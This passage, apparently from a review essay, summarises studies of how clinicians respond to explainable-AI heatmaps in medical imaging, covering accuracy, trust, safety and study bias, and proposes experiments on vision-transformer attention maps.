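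Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians and rated about 60 percent of them as having a high risk of bias. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy unaided, 87.7 percent with the model's prediction, and 88.5 percent with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31 percent of the changes the neurosurgeons made after seeing it were wrong. In another of the stronger studies, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during their normal work, and their diagnoses did not change.

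Heatmaps also seem to do little to protect people from a model's mistakes. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heatmaps did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed these maps by hand, so a faulty heatmap algorithm can't explain the result. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe. Explanations raised trust more often than they improved safety. Of the 33 studies that directly measured trust, 24 found an increase. Only six studies directly measured safety, and two of them found a benefit. Instead of an ordinary heatmap, one of those two showed clinicians similar past cases, and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis.

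*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favorable result. Three radiologists read 912 images, and with Grad-CAM their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent and their reading time fell by about a quarter. However, they always read the images without the heatmap first, so having already seen the images may explain both improvements.

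A heatmap can help when the viewer already knows what to look for. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* compared clinicians who saw only a model's prediction with clinicians who also saw heatmaps. For one person with Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition, the heatmap group improved more. An expert suggested that the map had drawn attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. The clinicians could use this cue because they had been trained to recognize what it meant. The researchers picked this image and one other because the groups differed strongly on them, so the example shows a possible benefit but not how common it is.

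An implausible heatmap can also lead people to reject a correct prediction. In a breast ultrasound case from *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), the model correctly classified a lesion as malignant. Seven of eight readers thought the heatmap marked the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of benign. No comparison group read the case without a heatmap, so they might have kept that diagnosis anyway.

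### The missing experiments on vision transformers

Experiments of this kind on vision transformers are rare. Ud Din and colleagues counted 101 uses of explanation methods in the medical studies, and only two were attention maps. Many recent studies outside medicine ask people for their opinion instead of giving them a task with a checkable answer, so they measure the plausibility of heatmaps rather than their faithfulness to the model. In *AIM* (2025), 107 participants compared pairs of Grad-CAM maps and chose the new model's maps 70.7 percent of the time. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people ranked heatmaps of paintings, including some from LeGrad.

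Clinicians' reviews can have the same gap. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 Grad-CAM maps at 4.39 out of 5 on average, but every map came from a correct prediction. Maps for wrong predictions might have looked just as plausible.

With vision transformers, people will probably still have trouble telling what the model used in a highlighted region, because a heatmap shows only where the region is. They will probably also tend to accept a map that covers the object, as they did with older models. High-norm tokens can add a false peak on plain background, a problem the older experiments could not have measured. The peak could make people reject a correct prediction or suspect that the model relies on a cue it doesn't use. Registers remove the peak, but the cleaner map may make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. An experiment could measure both effects by showing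 people the same correct and incorrect predictions with the original map, the cleaned map or no map.
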